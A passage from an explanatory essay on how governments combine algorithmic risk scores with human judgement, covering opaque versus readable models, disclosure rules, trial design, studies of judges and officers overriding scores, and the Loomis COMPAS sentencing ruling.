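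Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, confirms that the neural network was accurate on test data. Developers usually test a model on past cases kept out of its training. If the asthma patients in those cases had also received intensive care, a model that gave them low scores would have been right. Caruana (2022), in the slides for a talk called *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do with their usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know how that patient would do without it.

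In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of readable model:

log odds of death = baseline + effect of age + effect of asthma + … + effects of some pairs of features

Each effect is a graph that a doctor can inspect and redraw. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers hadn't recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, although some of their models were readable, so a readable model doesn't guarantee that people will find every mistake.

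In this case, making the model readable reduced its accuracy little or not at all. The new model ranked pairs of patients correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for two less readable methods. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the new model.

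Size is a more serious limit. Caruana and colleagues built a similar model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained its predictions for three patients instead of presenting the whole model. Rulemakers could use a model like that to check individual scores, but they would struggle to read it as a rule.

### Buying a tool that the seller won't explain

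The pneumonia researchers could at least examine their own models. Many agencies have no data scientists, so they hire outside developers or buy a finished product. Strandburg notes that confidentiality agreements often severely limit what the developers tell the agency, and may prevent almost any disclosure to the public.

Opacity can stop rulemakers from designing a sensible way to combine a tool's score with human judgement. Suppose a hotline's rulemakers are considering an exception for families where the person named in earlier reports has left the home. If the tool already takes departures into account, the exception would count the same fact twice. The tool's feature list might quickly show whether it does, but the contract may prevent the rulemakers from seeing the list.

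Strandburg compares data scientists to economists, who can't simply take a model made for one setting and use it in another. Someone who understands the new setting has to examine the model's assumptions first. User manuals and training may be enough for people who operate a tool, but are unlikely to be enough for people who write decision criteria around it.

Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) found in *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* that technologists inside federal agencies, rather than contractors, had created many of the most compelling public tools. Strandburg thinks in-house development is too ambitious for most rulemakers, but suggests that larger bodies hire a data scientist to work with contractors and that smaller ones share the cost of one. Bell warns that an agency's leaders may find data specialists even harder to manage than the officials those specialists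 replace, because the specialists choose the training data and make later adjustments that the leaders may not understand.

### Instructing adjudicators and revising the scheme

If the score isn't binding, the rulemakers have to say when an adjudicator may depart from it. With an opaque tool, telling screeners to depart from the score "when it gives too little weight to recent changes" is useless, because they can't see the weights. Rulemakers who have the tool's feature list can more safely allow departures based on specific facts that aren't on it.

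Opacity also makes it harder to correct a failing scheme. The pneumonia researchers could fix the asthma problem in their logistic regression by changing one weight. If the developers of an inscrutable model deleted asthma from its features, the model might still give many of the same patients low scores because of related facts, such as wheezing. The developers would have to retrain and retest the model, and they might still miss other mistakes. If the tool is secret, the agency may also depend on the vendor to make the change. A vendor could even alter the agency's criteria through a routine update, without the rulemakers deciding anything.

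However, once someone has found and fixed an error, an automated tool applies the correction to every new case, whereas officials may forget a new instruction or resist it. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, Coglianese (2020) observes that it is easier to retrain one algorithm than two million government employees.

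### Publishing what developers can explain

When a US agency makes a regulation, it usually publishes the text and invites comments. Readers of an ordinary rule can work out how it would treat any case they can imagine, but they can't do this with an inscrutable model. If the law required enough detail for that, agencies couldn't include inscrutable models in their regulations. Strandburg thinks a ban is right for some decisions, but she fears that a general ban would backfire. Policymakers want these tools, so agencies and courts might respond by narrowing the circumstances in which the law requires an explanation.

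The opposite approach is to pretend that the tool isn't a rule and needs no explanation. Strandburg suspected in 2019 that this was closer to what agencies were doing, and considers it worse than a ban because it deprives the public even of explanations that developers could easily give.

Her middle course permits inscrutable tools but requires agencies to explain everything about them that people can understand.

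| What the agency does | Information |
|---|---|
| Publishes it as part of the rule | Which criteria the tool assesses and which are left to people; the features; the outcome variable; the combination scheme |
| Puts it in the record that supports the rule | A summary of the training data and where they came from; how the developers tested the tool; the results |
| May keep it confidential | The training data themselves, to protect privacy; possibly some technical details |

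Under this proposal, nobody could cite trade secrecy to withhold anything in the first row, and agencies would not sign confidentiality agreements covering the second row. Outsiders could then question whether the outcome variable is a fair substitute for the real concern, or whether adjudicators have enough freedom to depart from the score. They might also notice that the training data leave out a group of people. Selbst and Barocas would have developers also document the options they considered and rejected, because evidence of careful choices can help justify a model whose patterns are not intuitive.

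Disclosure of this kind gives people a chance to find mistakes, but they may still miss them. In the pneumonia case, the published information would have shown that the model used asthma as a feature, predicted death and drew its data from hospital patients. A doctor who read it might have asked whether treatment explained why the asthma patients survived. But the project's own medical experts knew all of this, and Strandburg notes that they identified the problem only after examining a readable model. She accepts that rulemakers will anticipate problems better if they can read the rule. In her view, deciding whether a particular tool is worth the remaining risk is a value judgement for agenda setters, including the public where appropriate.

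### Whether testing can replace understanding

Coglianese is more confident that agencies can manage without reading the model. He compares machine learning with existing government, where officials have biases, get tired and forget things, and where it can be hard to explain how a group reached its decision. Machine learning can be faster, more accurate and more consistent, and can handle more cases. Before adopting it, an agency should check that it has a well-defined objective, a repeated task and plenty of data.

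He also argues that good test results can be a reason to rely on a tool. An official who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature doesn't need to know exactly how a thermometer works, only that it is accurate. Similarly, an agency could describe a tool's objective and data and show that the tool works as designed. Advisory committees, peer reviewers and members of the public could examine the main design choices.

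The comparison with existing government is fair. The age limit for pilots was readable and still grounded healthy people. The thermometer analogy is less convincing, because a thermometer measures the very thing the rule is about, and an inspector can check it against another thermometer. The pneumonia networks predicted deaths accurately among patients who had received the usual care, but using them to decide who should receive that care would have been dangerous. A test therefore has to match how the agency will use the tool.

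An agency can go further and test the whole procedure, including the people who use the score. Suppose a hotline is considering three schemes. In the first, screeners see the score and then decide. In the second, they record their own estimate and a formula combines it with the score. In the third, high scores are binding and screeners decide the rest. The agency could randomly assign each team of screeners to a scheme, then compare harm to children, the number of investigations and staff time. It would assign teams rather than single cases because screeners who switched between schemes would carry habits from one to another.

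A trial of the whole scheme could include a secret or inscrutable tool, because nobody would need to know how the tool works. The results would also include the effects of screeners ignoring the score, copying it or counting the same fact twice, which nobody could predict by reading the model. The MASAI trial tested a whole scheme for mammograms in this way.

The agency would have to choose its measure of harm carefully. If it counted confirmed cases of abuse, it would probably find more of them under a scheme that had it investigate more families, even if that scheme protected no more children. A better measure would be something that other people record whether or not the agency investigates, such as hospital treatment for serious injuries.

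### Outcomes seen for only some people

Rulemakers will want to use past cases to decide which schemes are worth a trial. But the selective labels problem limits what they can learn from those cases, because courts have no outcomes for detained defendants and lenders have none for applicants they refused.

Suppose judges released 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those 600 missed court. A proposed scheme would also release 600, but it would detain 100 people whom the judges released, 30 of whom missed court, and release 100 whom the judges detained. The scheme would reduce missed court dates only if fewer than 30 of the 100 people the judges detained would have missed court. Nobody knows how many would have, because they were in jail.

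If released defendants with similar scores missed court 20 percent of the time, the obvious estimate is that 20 of the 100 detained defendants would have missed court too. The proposed scheme would then lead to 80 missed court dates instead of 90. But the judges may have detained these people because of private information, such as evidence that they were planning to flee. If 40 of them would have missed court, the total would be 100, and the scheme would be worse than the judges.

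Estimates of what a tool could achieve often depend on assumptions like these. Strandburg cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues that found machine learning could reduce the jailed population by 42 percent without increasing crime. To produce such a figure, researchers have to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. The asthma problem was similar, because the hospitals had usually seen how patients with asthma did with intensive care, not how they would have done at home.

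A randomised trial avoids part of the difficulty by comparing the total number of missed court dates under each scheme. If two schemes detain the same number of people and one leads to fewer missed dates, that one is better on this measure, and nobody has to guess what each detainee would have done. But if one scheme detains more people, it may reduce missed dates simply by keeping them in jail. The trial also can't show how many detainees would have returned to court unless judges release some people they would otherwise detain. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where Caruana and colleagues say it usually isn't ethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

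### Rare cases and new ones

Even a large trial can miss a serious mistake about an unusual kind of case. Suppose a hotline's tool greatly underestimates the danger in one kind of referral, which makes up one in 500. A trial with 5,000 referrals under each scheme would include only about ten of this kind in each group. If the mistake raises the share of these children who come to harm from 10 to 30 percent, about three of the ten would be harmed instead of one. Chance could easily produce that difference, and it would hardly affect the overall results.

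The agency would need about 31,000 referrals under each scheme to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the mistake. It would also need to know which kind of referral to examine. If it compared 200 kinds at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about ten would appear to differ by chance alone. With a readable model, rulemakers could look for a suspicious weight first and design the test around it, as the pneumonia researchers could have done with asthma.

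A trial also can't include circumstances that arise after it ends. Strandburg points out that there is no computational measure of how well a model will handle cases nobody has seen yet. A hotline might later receive reports about a new drug, or callers might change what they say once they learn what leads to an investigation. The agency could watch for such changes by continuing to investigate a small random sample of the referrals that its scheme would close. This would give it some idea of how many dangerous cases it was missing, but would mean investigating some families without any particular reason to suspect them.

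## What happened where courts and agencies used these schemes?

Courts and agencies have used several of these schemes for years, and their records often show how frequently adjudicators overrode the tool. This override rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A judge may override a recommendation because she has information the tool didn't use, or because she disagrees with where the rulemaker put the threshold. She may also follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong, to avoid some of the blame if the case goes badly.

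### Kentucky's recommendation to release

After police in Kentucky book someone into jail, a pretrial officer interviews the person, works out a risk score and telephones a judge, who decides on bail within a few minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

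In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum a defendant must pay to leave jail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scheme was advisory, so a judge could decline the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

The checklist stayed the same. Judges could already ask for the risk levels, and those who asked learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation. Yet the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, while the share of high-risk defendants hardly changed.

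The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some of them may not have done before. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it. Before the law, scoring 13 instead of 14 changed a defendant's label from "high" to "moderate" and raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points. After the law, the lower score also brought a recommendation, and the chance rose by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation therefore added an estimated 6.2 percentage points.

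That estimate is slightly too high if some judges had not heard the labels before the law. Albright estimated how often judges had used the labels by comparing cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The difference was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

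| Cases | Released without money bail, for comparison | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | About 50% |
| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | 15 | 22% |
| Just below the high-risk line | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |

Anyone could see that the misdemeanour defendants were low risk, so hearing the label for the first time can't explain much of the increase. An earlier version of the paper reported an effect of 50 percent near the high-risk line, and McKay's *Who decides?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2025) repeats that figure.

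Even after the law, judges set money bail for roughly half of the people the law recommended releasing without bail. This high override rate reflects the legislature's threshold as much as the judges' behavior. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32 percent without money bail. Albright calculates that recommending release without money bail only for defendants with fewer than 4 points would have matched the judges' existing release rate. With that threshold, the override rate could have been much lower even if judges had made the same decisions.

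The effect may also have faded. The Intercept (2020) reported a 13-point increase in releases without bail in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. But Megan Stevenson's evaluation found that once officials stopped promoting the tool, judges' use of it fell as sharply as it had risen. Albright's study measured bail decisions rather than what defendants did afterwards, so it cannot show whether the additional releases were good decisions.

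### Blame as a reason to follow a recommendation

Judges may have changed their decisions without new information about the defendant because, as McKay points out, mistakes in bail, as in lending, are visible only when the decision-maker is lenient. Everyone can see the error if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if the person she detains would have behaved well.

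Albright's model assumes that a judge compares the expected cost to her own reputation of each choice. She sets money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × blame for detention

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of missing court or committing a crime if released, and she expects 10 units of blame if that happens. Money bail would lead to detention 60 percent of the time, and she expects 3 units of blame for detaining someone. Her expected blame is then 2.0 units for release and 1.8 for money bail, so she sets bail. If the law recommends release, she can point to the legislature when something goes wrong, which might reduce the blame from 10 units to 8. Her expected blame for release falls to 1.6, so she releases the defendant, even though she still thinks the chance of misconduct is 20 percent.

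The Kentucky results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because Albright didn't observe what judges were thinking. Judges might instead have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. Some anecdotal evidence supports blame as a motive. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Leniency can therefore carry more risk of blame when the recommendation is to detain, and less when it is to release.

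Elections provide stronger evidence, because they change how much blame matters to a judge without changing the defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct by defendants changed little. An agency that looked only at override rates would have seen compliance improve during the campaign, although the decisions were apparently no more accurate.

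### One recommendation, different effects by race

A uniform recommendation doesn't produce uniform decisions if some adjudicators follow it more than others. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined this by race. Before the law, Kentucky's judges released low- and moderate-risk black and white defendants without money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants, and a racial gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

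If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference arose between judges rather than within any one judge's decisions. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants were black, while in a handful more than 30 percent were. Judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for a 10-point increase in the share of black defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

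In laboratory experiments, people have weighted scores differently by a defendant's race, but a gap like Kentucky's can arise without this. If judges in mostly white counties follow the recommendation and judges in more diverse counties ignore it, white defendants will benefit more across the state, even if each judge treats defendants of all races alike. Albright suggests that judges in more diverse counties may have felt that the law gave them less political cover, but the data don't establish whether this was the reason. The 2025 revision of the paper omits the analysis by race.

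### Which judges improve on the tool

Kentucky shows that recommendations affect decisions. To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers have to compare actual outcomes with those that would have followed if the judge had obeyed the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool there recommends release or detention, and judges may override either recommendation. They often did, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

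Because a judge can reduce misconduct by detaining more people, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70 percent with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many would have committed misconduct because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 80 percent of the low-scoring group, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90 percent of a similar group, and 14 percent of them do. If the trend continues, 15 percent would commit misconduct if the court released everyone in the group.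 The method depends on that extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with following the tool at the same release rate. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, while the remaining 10 percent did better and so achieved complementarity. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

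The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also resembled the others in age and other demographics, political affiliation and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that capped the override rate would therefore have restricted the successful judges about as much as the others.

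The successful judges seem to have differed from the others in their use of private information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The successful judges made better decisions than the algorithm's predictions of them, which suggests that the unrecorded facts they used improved their decisions. The other judges did worse than the predictions, so whatever else they took into account made their decisions less accurate.

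Several patterns suggest why some judges were less successful than others. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and they overreacted to bad news. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in accuracy. This also fits the blame explanation, since such an arrest reminds a judge that releasing someone can damage her reputation. In a survey, the successful judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful ones attached more importance to demographic factors such as race.

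Letting only the top 10 percent of judges override the algorithm would require enough cases to identify those judges reliably, and continued checks as circumstances changed. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts might instead teach judges which unrecorded facts are useful. They have not tested whether such training works, and the survey can't establish whether considering a defendant's finances helps judges succeed or whether successful judges merely happen to consider them.

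Override rates seem more informative in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who overrode a job-testing tool more often ended up with worse hires. A high override rate can be a warning, but an employer would need to compare hiring results at different override rates before treating it as one.

### Judges who have other goals

The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so evaluating them by how well they predict it is reasonable. Sentencing judges also have to consider how much punishment someone deserves, so they may depart from a risk score even when they completely agree with its prediction.

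Virginia gave judges risk scores for some non-violent felonies and recommended alternatives to prison for the lowest-risk defendants, but judges did not have to follow the recommendations. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom courts have long treated as less to blame for their crimes, even though youth strongly predicts reoffending.

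A judge may be right to show leniency towards a 19-year-old with a high risk score, even if it is a mistake by the tool's measure. A more accurate score would not resolve this conflict, because the rulemaker chose to predict reoffending and the judge also cares about culpability. If the legislature wanted age to count towards both, it could have the tool estimate risk and the judge assess culpability, then use a grid to combine them.

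Judges can also cite a score for reasons that have little to do with prediction. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of them. Hearings there typically last about five minutes, and judges must get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose no more restrictions than necessary and withstand public criticism. Esthappan found that they cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased these pressures.

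If a judge cites high scores when she detains people but doesn't mention the low scores of others she detains, her record will make it look as if she followed the tool, even though the scores may not have influenced her decisions. Interviews are a good way to discover this behaviour, which court data can easily hide, but they can't show how common it is.

Some overrides can be missing from the records altogether. Esthappan cites research on "criteria tinkering", in which court officers adjust what they enter into a tool until the score agrees with their own view. The agency then records agreement, although the officer has effectively overruled the tool. Judges' own reports of how they use scores should be treated with similar care. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations, whereas Kentucky's judges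 declined their tool's recommendations about half the time. The survey covered different places and tools, so this doesn't prove that judges exaggerate, but it's a good reason to check records as well as asking judges.

Pennsylvania's judges ignored their sentencing tool. A researcher who interviewed them reports, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the most common reason was that they didn't find it helpful. Campaigners, lawyers and academics had objected to the tool for years, and persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove its most controversial parts, including the risk scores that judges would have seen, which left judges with little to use. An override rate would be almost meaningless here, because a judge who never looks at the recommendations will still agree with some of them.

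### A trial that chose at random who saw the score

In all of these places, researchers had to work out what would have happened without the tool, or without the override. The most direct way to measure a score's effect is to provide it in randomly chosen cases. *Discretion in the Loop* credits Kosuke Imai and colleagues with the first randomised field experiment of this kind in American criminal justice. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. The judge saw the assessment in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it.

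Seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did after release. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later found that seeing it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. They also estimated that following the tool mechanically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that the tool did better than most judges. But the two studies involved different tools, courts and ways of measuring accuracy. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate, while a court that follows a tool mechanically must use the threshold the rulemaker set. If that threshold is badly chosen, even a good score can produce worse decisions than a judge would make. It is therefore more useful to a rulemaker to compare judges' decisions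 with the recommendations her adjudicators would actually receive.

The trial's cases with and without the score were alike on average, so comparing them doesn't depend on extrapolating from lenient judges. Its results are a much weaker guide to other courts, where judges might give the same score more weight.

### Overrides that need a supervisor's approval

A rulemaker can make a recommendation harder to decline without making it binding. On Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, a screener who wanted to close a referral with one of the highest scores needed a supervisor's approval. The scheme was still advisory in that people had the last word, but two of them had to agree before the agency departed from the score.

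For a time, a software fault gave the tool wrong values for some of its inputs, so it showed screeners some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

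The screeners did this without understanding the model. They could look at the family's records and hear what the caller said, so they had independent knowledge of some of the facts the tool had got wrong. This is encouraging for opaque tools, but only for errors of this kind. A screener who sees a long history of reports and a very low score has good reason to suspect a fault. She would find it much harder to notice that the tool had used correct records but learned to give one of them too much weight, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. The episode also does not show that the screeners' overrides were better than the tool's scores when it was working properly.

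Being able to check a recommendation is only useful if somebody has the time and a reason to do it. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which court staff had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Defendants received longer sentences than they otherwise would have when the recommendation was too high, and shorter ones when it was too low. The guidelines were readable, so the judges could have redone the arithmetic, but evidently many didn't.

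Requiring a supervisor's approval might improve decisions by stopping careless overrides or by discouraging screeners from departing from the score unless they were sure. It might equally discourage good overrides, because asking a supervisor takes time and draws attention to a screener who may turn out to be wrong. Screeners still made some good overrides when scores were faulty, but only a comparison with screeners who didn't need approval could show how many the requirement prevented.

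### Recommendations that point in one direction

Some schemes favour one outcome over the other. Kentucky's law recommended release for most defendants but never recommended detention. A judge had to give a reason for setting money bail against the recommendation, but not for following it. The reason could be as short as two words, but release still took slightly less effort.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved in the opposite direction in 2017, when it stopped its detention tool from recommending release. Officers use the tool when deciding whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. Albright reports David Hausman's finding that release rates then fell by 50 percent. Officers could still release people, but although the tool now recommended detention much more often, they overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors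 also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

As an invented example, suppose the tool had recommended release for 20 of every 100 people, and officers had followed it in 18 of those cases. After the change, it recommends detention for all 100, and officers release only 9 of the 20 it would previously have recommended for release. The agency would still record agreement in at least 91 cases out of 100. Officers would appear to agree with the tool both before and after the change, even though they had switched from releasing to detaining many similar people.

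The change in recommendations may not explain all of the fall in releases, because ICE altered the tool's risk predictions at the same time. Albright notes that the two effects cannot be separated here, although they can be in the Kentucky data. Officers may also have responded to the agency's wider priorities. But they did not correct for the change, as they would need to if an agency relied on human review to catch a badly designed recommendation.

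The same problem affects the evidence from VioGén in Spain, where officers almost always kept the calculated risk level. If the woman comes to harm, an officer who kept the level can say he followed the system, while one who lowered it is responsible for the decision. Officers therefore have a reason to accept a level they think is too high, apart from any anchoring effect. They have less reason to accept one they think is too low, because they risk little blame for raising it, except over the cost of the extra protection. Counting upward and downward changes separately would be more informative than one overall figure, particularly if an audit also recorded what happened to the women in each group.

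### College advisers who knew more than the tool

The main argument for letting people depart from a score is that they may have information the score lacks, but most agencies don't record that information. Georgia State University recorded it in a trial that ran for several years. The university randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to ordinary advising or to a more intensive programme. In the intensive programme, specially trained advisers received alerts from a tool that predicted academic risk. They also reviewed students' degree plans, and they decided how to use the alerts and what help to offer.

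After four years, students in the programme had earned an average of six more credits, and their grade-point averages were 0.16 higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 percent higher. Because students were randomly assigned, these results are good evidence that the whole programme worked. They can't show how much the tool contributed, because the same students also received more attention from better-prepared advisers.

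*Discretion in the Loop* examines 5,269 meetings held by those advisers, who recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave in each and wrote 1,888 comments. It adapts the test that Alur and colleagues used with emergency physicians. The adapted test checks whether students who received a particular kind of help later had different grades, or different rates of staying enrolled, from others with similar recorded facts. A difference may mean that the adviser acted on private information.

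Five kinds of help passed this test, and together they made up about two-thirds of all the help advisers gave. Judging by advisers' comments, their private information seems to have included students' money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, which came up in conversation but weren't in the university's records.

The test is less conclusive here than it was with physicians, because an adviser's decision is meant to change the outcome. If tutoring worked, tutored students would have got better grades than similar untutored students even if advisers had chosen them at random. Their better grades therefore wouldn't show that the advisers had chosen well. *Discretion in the Loop* treats the test as one that expert choices must pass but other choices can pass too, and proves that records of past decisions alone can't show whether the choices were expert.

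The university could test whether the advisers chose well by letting them pick the students they thought would benefit most from tutoring, then offering it at random to half of those students and half of a similar group they hadn't picked. If tutoring helped the first group more, the advisers' choices would have helped direct it to students who benefited more. The researchers also didn't have the risk scores advisers saw at the time, so they couldn't tell when an adviser had departed from an alert or calculate an override rate.

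Eleven institutions took part in the wider trial, and the programme had significant positive effects only at Georgia State. The others had the same general plan of alerts, reviews and targeted help. If Georgia State did better because of what its few advisers learned from talking to students, another university could buy similar software and still not get the same results.

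## What do laws require of the combination?

Laws on automated decisions often require a human to take part, but they seldom specify how that person should combine the tool's score with their own assessment. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court cases about human oversight of public-sector tools. Twenty of them, all enacted or proposed legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, the least demanding of the three approaches the paper identifies. This restriction rules out a scheme in which the tool decides a case without anyone looking at it. It still allows an advisory score, a presumption with exceptions, or a rule that the person and the tool must agree, although these schemes can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts.

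### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling goes into more detail. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a presentence report with three COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis high on pretrial risk, risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

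Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he couldn't check how the tool had weighed the facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. But it restricted how judges may use such scores.

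| | The ruling |
|---|---|
| A judge may use the score | To divert low-risk offenders from prison; to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community; to set the terms of probation and supervision |
| A judge may not use it | To decide whether to imprison someone; to decide how severe the sentence is; as the "determinative factor" in whether community supervision would be safe |
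| A judge must | Explain the other factors that independently support the sentence |

Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must also list these limits and give five warnings. The developer, Northpointe, keeps the weights secret. The scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals. Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Northpointe designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

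### Can a judge follow that instruction?

The ruling creates an advisory scheme in which the judge's reasons other than the score must be enough to support the sentence. It is unclear how much the score can then count. Suppose a judge grants probation when she thinks the chance of reoffending is below 50 percent. She estimates 40 percent from the file alone, and the tool gives 70. If she moves her estimate more than a third of the way towards the score, she refuses probation, so the score has changed the outcome.

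The court didn't define "determinative," which could mean either that the score made the difference or that nothing else mattered. Under the first reading, a judge may use the score only when it doesn't change the outcome, while under the second, the judge may let it decide every close case. The court didn't have to choose, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to explain that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them. By the dictionary definitions she quoted, considering a factor includes weighing it with others, while relying on it means depending on it. But a factor that a judge weighs with others can still decide a close case.

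The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to reconcile. A judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison, but may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison. These rules would be consistent if judges could use scores only to keep people out of prison. But the court also allowed judges to consider the score when assessing whether community supervision would be safe, and for Loomis the alternative to supervision was prison. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a reprinted ProPublica report, quotes the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin as saying that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

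Another problem was that the scores overlapped with the other evidence. The trial judge said that they reinforced what he had concluded from Loomis's criminal history and his record on supervision. But according to the developer's guide, which the court cited, the scores depend largely on criminal history. The answers in Loomis's COMPAS report included at least five returns to custody while on parole and four new charges or arrests while on probation. The judge was therefore using the scores to corroborate facts that had been used to calculate them. The requirement that other factors "independently support" the sentence doesn't prevent this, because those factors need only be sufficient without the score and can rest on the same evidence.

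The list of questions could have alerted the judge to the overlap, but because the weights were secret, he couldn't tell how much new information the score added, if any. The parties couldn't even agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that it was a risk factor. The state replied that the tool assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same gender. A judge would need to know which was right to interpret a score. If gender is a risk factor, an 8 should mean about the same risk for a man as for a woman. If the tool ranks women only against women, a woman with an 8 is high risk for a woman, but her risk could be much lower than that of a man with an 8. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, but didn't establish how the tool used it.

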